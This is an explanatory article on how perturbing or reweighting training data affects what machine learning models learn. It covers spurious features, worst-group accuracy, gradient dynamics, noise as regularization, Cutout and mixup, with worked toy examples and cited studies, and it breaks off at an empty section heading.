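# Making training data harder: perturbation, difficulty-weighted sampling and model robustness

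## What does it mean to make training data harder?

Making training data harder means changing a machine learning model's training examples, or how often each appears, so that the model makes more or larger errors during training than it would on the original data. The usual purpose is robustness, which means that the model keeps performing as intended when its inputs differ from the training data. One simple method is to alter the examples by adding noise, hiding parts of them or applying the worst small change an attacker could find. Another is to leave the examples as they are and show the model the difficult ones more often. Researchers have tried both on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. Robustness is always relative to a specific change, such as fog or a new camera location, because a model can perform well under one change and fail under another.

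### Training on an average

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. The training data are $n$ pairs, each with an input $x_i$ and the right answer $y_i$, or label. A loss function $\ell$ turns each of the model's answers into a penalty. With two classes, labelled +1 and -1, the usual choice is the log-loss:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f_\theta(x)}\right)$$

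The sign of $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's answer and its size is the confidence. The product $y f_\theta(x)$, the margin, is positive when the answer is right. A confident right answer costs almost nothing, and the penalty for a wrong one grows with its confidence. Training then works by gradient descent: a program computes which small change to $\theta$ would lower the average loss, makes that change, and repeats the step many thousands of times. The quantity it lowers is

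$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This is called empirical risk minimization. It is a sensible target if the model will later be used on the same mix of cases. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that most learning algorithms depend on that assumption.

Every example counts equally in the average, so a rare kind of case barely changes it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. On a test with the same mix, a network could misclassify every such picture and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The standard network they trained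 had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 60.0%.

That second figure is the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group in the test data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. The average therefore reflects performance on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, while the worst-group accuracy reflects performance on data mostly from the hardest group.

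### The cow on the beach

The standard illustration of a hidden failure comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels described only the scene (water, beach, seashore and so on) or the absence of people, and none named an animal. For the third photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

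Arjovsky and colleagues present this example as a "thought experiment" in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues actually trained such a network. Their classification experiments instead used camera-trap photographs of wild animals, and the error rate rose from 19% at camera locations in the training set to 41% at new ones. These results are better evidence than the cow example, which is more useful as an illustration.

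A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use, such as a change from photos of cows in pastures to photos of cows on beaches. The cow's shape is a core feature because it determines the right answer both before and after the shift. The grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

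Whether a property is spurious depends on where the model will be used. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) shows a photograph in which the owners in the background are critical to identifying the dog, and another of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. Always discarding the background would remove the misleading cue from the second photograph, but also the information needed to identify the dog in the first.

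Networks developed after 2018 also rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds progressively less related to the object's usual setting. Across 35 vision models, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points between the most and least related backgrounds. A minority of backgrounds, more often human-made scenes, showed the opposite trend.

### Two ways to make data harder, in one formula

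Both ways of making data harder fit into a small extension of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $t$ is a transformation of its input. In ordinary training, every $w_i$ is $1/n$ and $t$ leaves the input unchanged.

Perturbation changes $t$ and leaves the label alone. A random $t$ comes from a fixed menu (a patch over part of the picture, a sprinkle of noise) by a draw that takes no account of what the model currently gets wrong. A worst-case $t$ is the one that hurts the current model most, so the loss on each example becomes

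$$\max_{t \in T} \,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of changes the designer allows. The set has to be small enough that the label stays true, since an attacker free to repaint the whole picture could turn the cow into a camel. Training on worst-case inputs is the standard form of adversarial training, a term that covers any training on inputs chosen or altered to make the current model fail. It costs more than random perturbation because the search for the worst $t$ starts again every time the parameters move.

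Difficulty-weighted sampling changes $w$, the weight given to each example. Tripling an example's weight has the same effect on average as showing it three times as often, though the choice affects how noisy the individual training steps are.

Some weights stay fixed throughout training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weight each example in proportion to $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$, so that each group contributes equally regardless of size. This requires knowing the groups beforehand. Other weights follow the model's current loss. Hard example mining picks the examples with the highest loss in each training batch, so it needs no group labels. Group distributionally robust optimization, the method in the Waterbirds paper, minimizes the loss of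 whichever group currently has the highest loss.

On this account, a hard example is one on which a specified model has a high loss or a low success rate. For a game-playing agent, it might be a level the agent seldom finishes. Difficulty therefore depends on both the example and the model. A photo of a cow on a beach, for instance, is hard only for a model that relies on grass to recognize cows.

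### A toy data set

A data set with two numbers per example, a core feature and a spurious feature, can make all this exact. The label $y$ is +1 or -1, each half the time. The core feature equals $0.5y$ in every example. The spurious feature equals $2y$ in 95% of examples (the majority, cows on grass and camels on sand) and $-2y$ in the other 5% (the minority, cows on sand and camels on grass). The core feature therefore always predicts the label correctly, but it is only a quarter the size of the spurious feature.

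Several published papers use similar designs. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the same four kinds of point, with a core feature equal to $y$ and a spurious feature equal to plus or minus a constant times $y$. They require the core feature to predict the label perfectly, to rule out the easy explanation that the model needs the background for information the animal's shape does not supply. The cows-and-camels problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) has a larger difference in scale, with the animal feature at a hundredth of the background's scale.

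Take a linear model, $f(x) = a\,x_{\text{core}} + b\,x_{\text{spurious}}$. Its margin is $0.5a + 2b$ on every majority example and $0.5a - 2b$ on every minority example. With $a$ and $b$ positive, it gets the minority right only if $a$ is more than four times $b$. Here are two such models under the log-loss:

| Model | Loss, majority example | Loss, minority example | Average, 95/5 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
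|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0.08 | 1.70 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| $a=1$, $b=0$ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The model with $a=b=1$ has 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, while the model with $b=0$ classifies every example correctly. But the first model's average loss on the training mix is about a third of the second's, so choosing between them by average loss would select the model that misclassifies every cow on sand. If a distribution shift reversed the proportions in that mix, the first model's accuracy would drop from 95% to 5%.

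The core feature alone can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but only with a large coefficient. At $a=10$ and $b=0$, the loss is 0.007. The good solution can therefore reach a low loss, but gradient descent learns the larger, spurious feature first.

If the two groups are reweighted to count equally, the model that relies on the spurious feature has the higher loss and the ranking flips, as the last column of the table shows. A perturbation can have the same effect. If $t$ flips the sign of the spurious feature at random half the time, the expected loss of the $a=b=1$ model is again 0.89. If $t$ instead applies whichever of flipping and not flipping gives the higher loss, the model's loss is 1.70 on every example, the same as if all the weight went to the group with the higher loss.

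In this small example, changing $t$ and changing $w$ can therefore give the same training objective, but only if the perturbation changes the spurious feature and nothing else. Writing such a perturbation requires already knowing which feature is spurious, and photographs have no built-in way to change only the background. In practice, the two methods need different knowledge and can fail in different ways.

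The toy data set is also easier than real data in one respect, because it has only two features and so no noise that a model could use to memorize examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, study a similar problem in which each input has 298 additional features of pure noise. Their linear model uses that noise to fit the minority training examples, in effect memorizing them, and then does badly on new minority examples.

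### Harder data and more data

Collecting ten times as many examples from the same source does not make them harder. In the toy data set, the mix would still be 95 to 5 and any given model would have the same average loss, apart from random variation. More data can even make networks rely more on a spurious feature, as Nagarajan and colleagues found by duplicating images. They started with equal numbers of images in which the feature agreed and disagreed with the label, then duplicated the agreeing ones until the ratio was 10 to 1.

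Removing easy examples can also make training data harder. Removing 900 of every 950 majority examples from the toy set leaves an even mix a tenth of the original size, and the $a=b=1$ model's average loss on this mix is more than five times its average loss on the original set. Sagawa and colleagues cut down the majority groups in this way in their 2020 paper on overparameterization. A model large enough to fit every training example, given under 5% of the data, then did about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a smaller model given all of it.

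### The contrast with curriculum learning

Curriculum learning also manipulates the difficulty of training data and is easy to confuse with the methods above. It starts training on easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. The term comes from *Curriculum Learning* by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), who were inspired by how people and animals learn better when examples come in a meaningful order. They hypothesized that a curriculum speeds up training and, when the loss has many local minima, leads to better ones.

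*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) gives the original definition of a curriculum in a form close to the formula above. A curriculum is a sequence of reweightings of the training distribution in which the diversity of the data rises at each step, no example's weight falls, and the final step is the training distribution. The last condition distinguishes a curriculum from difficulty-weighted sampling. Because a curriculum ends with equal weights $w_i$, the model finishes training on the ordinary average loss. Difficulty-weighted sampling usually keeps the weights unequal, which changes the final training objective.

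Early in training, the two can select opposite examples. In self-paced learning, a variant that *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, the model trains only on examples whose current loss is below a threshold that rises over time. On the toy data set, with a model that already relies on the spurious feature, self-paced learning would start by dropping every minority example, while hard example mining would start by training on only those examples.

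The definition of "curriculum" is not settled. Wang and colleagues also record a looser definition, under which any sequence of reweightings is a curriculum, including hard example mining. The narrower definition, training on easy examples before hard ones, is more useful for distinguishing curricula from hard example mining.

Whether it is better to start with easy examples or to focus on hard ones depends on why the hard examples are hard. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (2018) distinguishes an example's loss under the best possible model from its loss under the current one. A photograph of a camel labelled "cow" is likely to have a high loss under both. When the two losses agree, starting with easy examples should work better, according to the paper's analysis. The minority examples in the toy problem have a high loss only under a model that relies on the spurious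 feature, and are no harder than the others for a model that uses only the core feature. When the two losses are unrelated, mining hard examples should work better, according to the paper.

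## Why would harder data change what a model learns?

Harder data changes what a model learns because it changes the gradient, the set of numbers that determines how far each training step moves each weight. A weight moves quickly when moving it would lower the loss on many examples at once. If a model could use either of two features to predict the same examples correctly, the feature whose weight moves faster produces most of the early improvement, and little error remains for the other to correct. Researchers call this competition between features. Altering or reweighting the examples can change which feature the model learns faster.

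### The first step on the toy data set

In the toy data set, the core feature is $0.5y$ and the spurious feature is $2y$, or $-2y$ in the conflicting 5% of examples. Gradient descent on the log-loss increases the linear model's weight on feature $j$ ($a$ for the core feature, $b$ for the spurious one) in proportion to

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, y_i\, x_{ij}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

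where $m_i$ is the margin on example $i$. (This is the gradient with its sign reversed, so that a positive number means the weight grows.) The factor $s_i$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. It is close to 0 for an example the model gets confidently right, so that example adds almost nothing to the sum.

Training starts with both weights at zero, which makes every $s_i$ equal to one half. The two gradients are then

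$$g_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.25, \qquad g_{\text{spurious}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 2) = 0.9$$

The spurious weight therefore starts out growing 3.6 times as fast as the core weight, even though the core feature is more reliable.

Suppose a perturbation now replaces the sign of the spurious feature with a coin flip in 80% of the examples. Their contributions to the spurious gradient cancel out on average, and the remaining 20% give a spurious gradient of 0.18. If reweighting instead gives the conflicting 5% of examples half of the total weight, the two groups cancel exactly and the spurious gradient is zero. The core gradient is 0.25 in both cases, so the core weight now grows faster than the spurious weight.

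These figures describe only the first step. After that, $s_i$ differs between examples, and each gradient depends on what the model has already learned.

### After the first step

The learning rate multiplies the gradient to give the size of a step. With a learning rate of 1, the first step on the original data takes the model to $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.9$. The model now classifies the 95% majority correctly, and $s_i$ on those examples has dropped from 0.5 to 0.13. The core feature still predicts every label, but the gradient on its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.08 because most of the examples that could have taught the model this feature now produce little error.

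The conflicting examples still have an $s_i$ of 0.84, so they keep pushing $a$ up and $b$ down. But they are only a twentieth of the data. Continuing the calculation, the model needs about 90 steps before it classifies them correctly:

| Training data | First gradient, core | First gradient, spurious | Steps until every example is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.90 | about 90 |
| Spurious sign random in 80% of examples | 0.25 | 0.18 | 3 |
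| Conflicting 5% given half the weight | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row needs three steps because the spurious feature is four times as large as the core feature. After one step, the core weight is larger than the spurious weight (0.25 against 0.18), but the spurious feature still determines the answer.

On this data set, harder data helps the model learn the core feature sooner, but the model would have learned it anyway, because with only two features it has no other way to get the conflicting examples right. A model with many noise features, like the one Puli and colleagues studied, can memorize those examples instead. Their $s_i$ then shrinks too, and almost nothing pushes the core weight up.

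### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers commonly use two terms for parts of this process. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones are more informative. *Gradient starvation* occurs when a feature that is learned quickly removes most of the error, leaving little gradient for learning a slower one. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) credit the work on simplicity bias to Shah and colleagues (2020) and cite Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) for the finding that networks learn easy features early and may never replace them with features that generalize better.

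Shah's group introduced "domino" images for studying simplicity bias, and Barsbey and colleagues extended them to ten classes. Each input combines a handwritten digit with a small photograph of an object. The object determines the label, but the digit also matches it in 90% of the training images. At the worst learning rate Barsbey's group tried, an 18-layer network fitted the whole training set but scored 26% on test images in which digit and object were unrelated, compared with 10% for guessing.

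A feature can be "simple" in several ways. In the toy data set, the spurious feature is easy because it is large. In the domino images, it is easy because digits are easier to tell apart than photographs of objects. Barsbey and colleagues also use a data set in which each feature is a string of bits and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd, which makes the shorter string the easier feature. They acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of an easy feature. If "easy" just means whatever the network learned first, the explanation is circular. It can make predictions only if ease is measured before training, for example by scale, frequency or length.

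Another account attributes reliance on spurious features to the solution that training eventually reaches. According to Barsbey and colleagues, the papers by Sagawa, Nagarajan and Puli and their colleagues trace this reliance to maximum-margin solutions, which make the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for weights of a given size. In the two-feature toy problem, that solution uses only the core feature, but with enough noise features it can keep the spurious one and memorize the exceptions. Changing the data early in training could be enough if early competition is the problem, but if the final solution is the problem, the change has to affect that solution too, and sample weights can lose their effect late in training.

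### A theorem about data augmentation

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, proved a version of this mechanism for a small neural network. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted or mirrored pictures. The usual explanations are that it gives the model more data or teaches the model to ignore the alteration. Shen and colleagues argue that it also changes how fast the network learns each feature.

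The data model divides each input into patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains the true signal $y v_k$, where $v_k$ is one of $K$ views of the class. For cows, one view might be a cow facing right and another a cow facing left. View $k$ appears in a share $\rho_k$ of the examples, and the first view is much more common than the others. A second patch contains random noise of typical length $\sigma$, drawn separately for each example. The remaining patches contain at most a weak signal for the wrong class, which matters only for the paper's comparison with linear models.

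The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch. When a match is weak, a filter's output is proportional to the strength of the match raised to a power $q$ of at least 3. A filter that already matches a feature slightly better than another therefore improves faster, which widens the gap.

Gradient descent can get an example right by learning its view or by memorizing its noise. Starting from small random weights of size $\sigma_0$, the two take roughly this long:

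$$T_{\text{view }k} \sim \frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\rho_k}, \qquad T_{\text{noise}} \sim \frac{n}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\sigma^{q}}$$

Every example that contains a view contributes to learning it, while only one example contributes to memorizing a given noise patch. Comparing the two times shows that the network learns view $k$ first if $n\rho_k$, the number of examples that contain it, is well above $\sigma^q$. If $n\rho_k$ is well below $\sigma^q$, the network memorizes those examples instead.

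According to the first theorem, a network trained without augmentation reaches perfect training accuracy without learning any of the rare views. It does little better than a coin flip on new examples with a rare view, so its overall error rate is at least about half the share of such examples. In the paper's sample setting, rare views make up half the data, so the error is at least about 25%.

The second theorem covers training with added copies of every example, transformed so that each view replaces another, until all $K$ views are equally common. Each view then appears in $n$ examples, which is enough for the network to learn all of them, and its test error goes to zero as $d$ grows.

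In slides for a conference talk, Shen and colleagues describe two ways augmentation can affect these formulas. It can raise $\rho_k$ for rare views, which makes a good feature easier to learn, and it can perturb the noise, which acts like a larger $n$ and slows memorization. Showing rare examples more often without altering them would also raise $\rho_k$, but it would repeat the same noise and so make that noise easier to memorize. This is a reason to expect perturbation and difficulty-weighted sampling to behave differently even when they favour the same feature.

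The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the transformations exchange the true views exactly, which in practice requires knowing what the views are. Flipping a photograph turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no transformation that simple turns a front view into a rear view. The proof also assumes that training takes small steps, each computed on the whole training set, and that there is a special activation function and far more dimensions than examples ($d$ much larger than $n^2$). For $d$ equal to one million, the paper's sample setting gives about 95 training examples and two views. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the paper's experiments, has 50,000 training examples of about 3,000 numbers each.

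The first theorem also applies only until the network fits every training example. Shen and colleagues say that longer training might still teach the network the rare views, although they expect the gradients to be small by then.

The theorems also do not cover spurious features such as grass. The paper sketches an argument, without a full proof, that a spurious feature grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. The toy calculation has the same form, with 0.95 minus 0.05 as the difference.

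### Moving a spurious feature by two pixels

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of spurious features on the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels square. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the pictures, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. They then trained a 20-layer network in three ways. The first used no augmentation and cropped each picture to its central 28 by 28 pixels. The second used random crops, a standard augmentation that moves everything in the picture. The third moved only the added row, by up to 2 pixels up or down, with a new random shift on every pass through the data. The test pictures had no added row.

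The third version is the most informative because it leaves the animals untouched, so it teaches the network nothing new about cats or dogs. When the rows started at positions 9 and 22, the shifts spread each over five positions and the two ranges never overlapped, so the row still identified the class perfectly in every picture that had one. Even so, the paper's accuracy curves, averaged over five runs, show that moving the row could improve accuracy on the clean test pictures. When the rows started next to each other, at 15 and 16, the shifted positions overlapped heavily, and test accuracy stayed about the same for almost any share of pictures with the row. This is less surprising, since the row had become a poor guide to the class.

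A perturbation can therefore weaken a shortcut without removing it, for example by spreading it over several positions. This also means the designer may not need to identify the shortcut exactly, as long as the perturbation disturbs it more than it disturbs the core feature. In some cases, random crops did even better than moving the row alone, but they also shift the animals, so the reason for the extra gain is less clear.

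Two more experiments test the other explanations of why augmentation works. In the first, the researchers fixed the training set at 50,000 pictures and replaced some of them with altered copies of the rest. As long as at least half were originals, an altered copy improved accuracy nearly as much as a new picture. With at most one altered copy of each picture, the network had little chance to learn to ignore shifts in general. In the second, a small network trained on artificial data in which the signal could appear at any of 15 positions. Adding examples with the signal at one position often left test accuracy unchanged or lowered it, unless the noise was very strong. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that augmentation works only by supplying more data.

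### Large learning rates have a similar effect

The theorem does not cover deep networks trained with large steps. Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect of step size by varying the learning rate while keeping the training data fixed. Across several data sets and network types, larger learning rates made the networks rely less on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable.

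The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tested. In all but the last row, the test set breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label. The last row gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the spurious feature and gender is the label.

| Data (core feature / spurious feature) | Network | Lowest | Highest |
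|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (shape / colour) | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits (shape / colour) | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Two digits (dim one / bright one) | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Domino images (object / digit) | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Domino images (object / digit) | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (gender / hair colour) | Swin Transformer, pretrained | 40.9% | 48.2% |

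The effect is large for some networks and almost absent for others. The simple fully connected network gained hardly anything on the domino images.

The proposed mechanism is that large learning rates in effect give more weight to the examples that conflict with the spurious feature. Networks learn the spurious feature first at any learning rate, so early in training they misclassify the conflicting examples. Large steps then make the weights grow quickly, and the network becomes very confident in its answers, right or wrong. The log-loss penalizes confident errors heavily. In the toy data set, the model with $a = b = 1$ gets 53% of its total loss from the conflicting examples. Doubling both weights leaves every answer the same but raises that share to 96%, so the next steps mostly correct for the conflicting examples.

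Barsbey and colleagues found that the peak share of the loss from conflicting examples during training correlated strongly with final accuracy. This fits the mechanism but does not establish it, because the learning rate also changes many other things. They describe their account as far from complete. They also tested an earlier suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates help by making the margins on different examples more equal. On two data sets, the average losses on agreeing and conflicting examples were closer together at the low learning rate, the opposite of what that suggestion predicts.

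These results suggest that the feature a network learns first doesn't always determine what it relies on later. Networks trained with a large learning rate also learned the spurious feature first, but later relied on it much less. In one network, large updates sharply reduced a unit's reliance on the spurious feature after that reliance had built up. Early training still mattered. On CIFAR-10, a network that started with a high learning rate and later switched to a lower one kept almost all of the benefit, as long as the high rate had lasted 1,000 steps.

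A method that makes the data harder could look effective only because it was compared with ordinary training that used a poor learning rate. On the coloured digits, a ResNet18 went from 68% to 90% when only the batch size was changed, and from 68% to 91% when only the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, was changed. Barsbey and colleagues therefore recommend well-chosen large learning rates as a baseline.

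### Models that already have features

The theorem and the toy calculation both start from weights that are zero or small and random. A pretrained model starts with features it learned from other data, so some features can have an advantage before the new training begins. The CelebA result suggests that the learning rate still matters for a pretrained model, though the gain was only about 7 points.

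*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* examines how features compete in a pretrained language model. It describes a project that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The project trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two ways. In one example, one category was computer code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. The model was then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it used, and it had learned to sort by language.

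The project ran 1,326 such contests between 37 features. It gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which feature the model would follow. The predictions were right 92.4% of the time for pairs that weren't used to fit the scores. Features that run through the whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest.

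What makes a feature strong depends on the training method. For a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, strength closely followed how much the feature changed those activations on average. This resembles the toy data set, where the larger feature wins. When the project trained the whole model, the size of this change predicted strength much less well, and some features won far more often than it would suggest. With whole-model training, an instruction naming the intended feature also usually shifted the model towards that feature, but it barely affected the probe.

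A single score per feature also misses some interactions. The fully trained model learned to sort by mood when confident passages were always happy and hedged ones always sad, but by confidence when the pairing was reversed. The write-up's author found no explanation for this, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident that the overall story is right.

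The two features never conflicted in these contests' training passages, so the data favoured neither. The scores therefore measure which feature a pretrained model relies on by default, but not how many conflicting examples, or how strong a perturbation, it would take to change that default.

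## What do random perturbations teach a model?

A random perturbation makes a model rely less on the features it disrupts. Gaussian noise hides weak signals, a mask hides parts of an object, and repainting a picture removes its texture. None of these changes depends on whether the disrupted feature is core or spurious, so a random perturbation can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut as well as reduce it.

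### Noise acts as a penalty on large weights

Gaussian noise is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero, added separately to each number in the input. Call its variance $s^2$. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with squared loss, the expected loss on an example with noise $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + 2(w\cdot x-y)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]$$

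The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. The draws for different features are independent, so the last term is $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean inputs with an added penalty of $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. The penalty is larger for large weights because they amplify the noise in their features.

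Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this result to neural networks. For small noise and squared loss, the penalty becomes

$$s^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how much the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly. In a linear model it is the weight $w_i$, which gives the earlier formula again. Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties that favour smooth functions in this way.

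Bishop's derivation initially includes a second term, which multiplies the function's curvature by the gap between the output and the average label at that input. In a sufficiently flexible network, this gap is almost zero at the minimum, so the term drops out. The equivalence therefore holds for the function at the minimum, but not at every step of training. Bishop also derived a similar penalty for the log-loss.

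### Noise can favour the shortcut

In the toy data set, the core feature is $0.5y$, so a predictor that uses only this feature needs a weight of 2 to output the label exactly. Its loss on clean data is zero and its noise penalty is $4s^2$. The spurious feature is four times as large, so a weight of 0.5 is enough. A predictor that uses only this feature gives the opposite label on 5% of examples. Each of those errors costs $2^2 = 4$, which adds 0.2 to the average loss, but the noise penalty is only $0.25s^2$. The shortcut becomes the cheaper choice when

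$$4s^2 > 0.2 + 0.25s^2$$

which happens once $s$ exceeds about 0.23. A model that can use both features switches at almost the same point. Minimizing the penalized loss over both weights gives these results:

| Noise $s$ | Loss, core only | Loss, spurious only | Best core weight | Best spurious weight | Margin on minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.66 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
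| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.28 | -0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.34 | -0.49 |

The last column is for clean minority examples, so a negative number means the model gets them wrong even without noise in the test data. The sign changes at $s \approx 0.24$. Without noise, the best linear model uses only the core feature and classifies everything correctly, so the noise causes these errors here.

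The linear model and the squared loss make the switch happen early, but a predictor that calculated exact probabilities from the noisy data would also switch eventually. On a clean minority example, it would weigh the core feature's log-odds of $0.5/s^2$ for the right answer against the spurious feature's log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for the wrong one. It would therefore follow the shortcut once $s$ exceeded about 0.41.

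Both switches happen because the core feature is small. The same amount of noise damages a small feature more than a large one, even if the small feature is more reliable. On photographs, equal noise on every pixel would hide faint markings before it hid a large area of green. Adding noise only to the toy data set's spurious feature would penalize only that feature's weight, so the core-only predictor would not be penalized.

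### Hiding part of the picture

Cutout covers a square of each training picture with zeros, in a new random position on every pass through the data. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) used squares of 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, half the width of each picture. The square might cover a dog's head on one pass and its legs on the next, which makes it harder for a network to depend on any single part.

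The centre of the square could fall anywhere in the picture, so some squares hung over the edge and covered less of it. DeVries and Taylor found that allowing this was critical to good performance, and suggested that the network needs to train on some pictures that are mostly visible. Cutout reduced an 18-layer network's error on ordinary test pictures from 4.72% to 3.99%. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell, eventually below the accuracy of training without Cutout.

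Cutout originally covered the image regions that had most strongly activated the network on the previous pass, which were often heads, legs or wheels. DeVries and Taylor found that covering random squares worked just as well in their tests, so they kept that simpler version.

Masking makes a model rely on more features, including spurious ones. Suppose training on the toy data set always hides one of the two features, chosen at random. The model then has to predict the label from each feature alone, and the best weights under squared loss are 2 for the core feature and 0.45 for the spurious one. It still classifies clean minority examples correctly, but its margin on them falls from 1 to 0.1. Masking therefore improves a model that has learned only the shortcut but worsens one that already uses only the core feature.

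### Blending two examples

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends of two randomly chosen examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a blended picture is 70% cow and 30% camel, so is its label. This is a perturbation only in a loose sense, because perturbations normally leave the label unchanged. The aim is to make the model's output change steadily between examples.

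Mixup makes individual examples harder to memorize. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained an 18-layer network. After ordinary training, its error on the corrupted training labels was 0.64%, so it had memorized nearly all of them, and its final test error was 44.6%. With strong mixup, its error was 85.7% on the corrupted labels and 12.7% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, mixup reduced a 50-layer network's error from 23.6% to 22.1% in the longer of two training runs.

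*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to changing each training example in a fixed way and then adding random perturbations with mean zero. It is therefore related to input noise, but it behaves differently on the toy data set. Let $r_i$ be a linear model's error on example $i$, the prediction minus the label. The error on a blend is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)r_j$. In the toy data set, errors on the two labels cancel, so the average squared error on blends is

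$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big]$$

This is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, so the best weights stay the same. Mixup therefore doesn't create the problem that noise created, but it doesn't give the core feature any extra advantage either.

That result depends on both the linear model and the squared loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with inputs -1, 0 and 1, where each label is the square of the input. Blending -1 and 1 equally gives an input of 0 with a label of 1, but the real example at 0 has a label of 0. The blends therefore pull the model away from a function that fits every real example. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) also constructs a case in which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training loss, but proves that it succeeds under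 fairly mild conditions.

### Chaining random distortions

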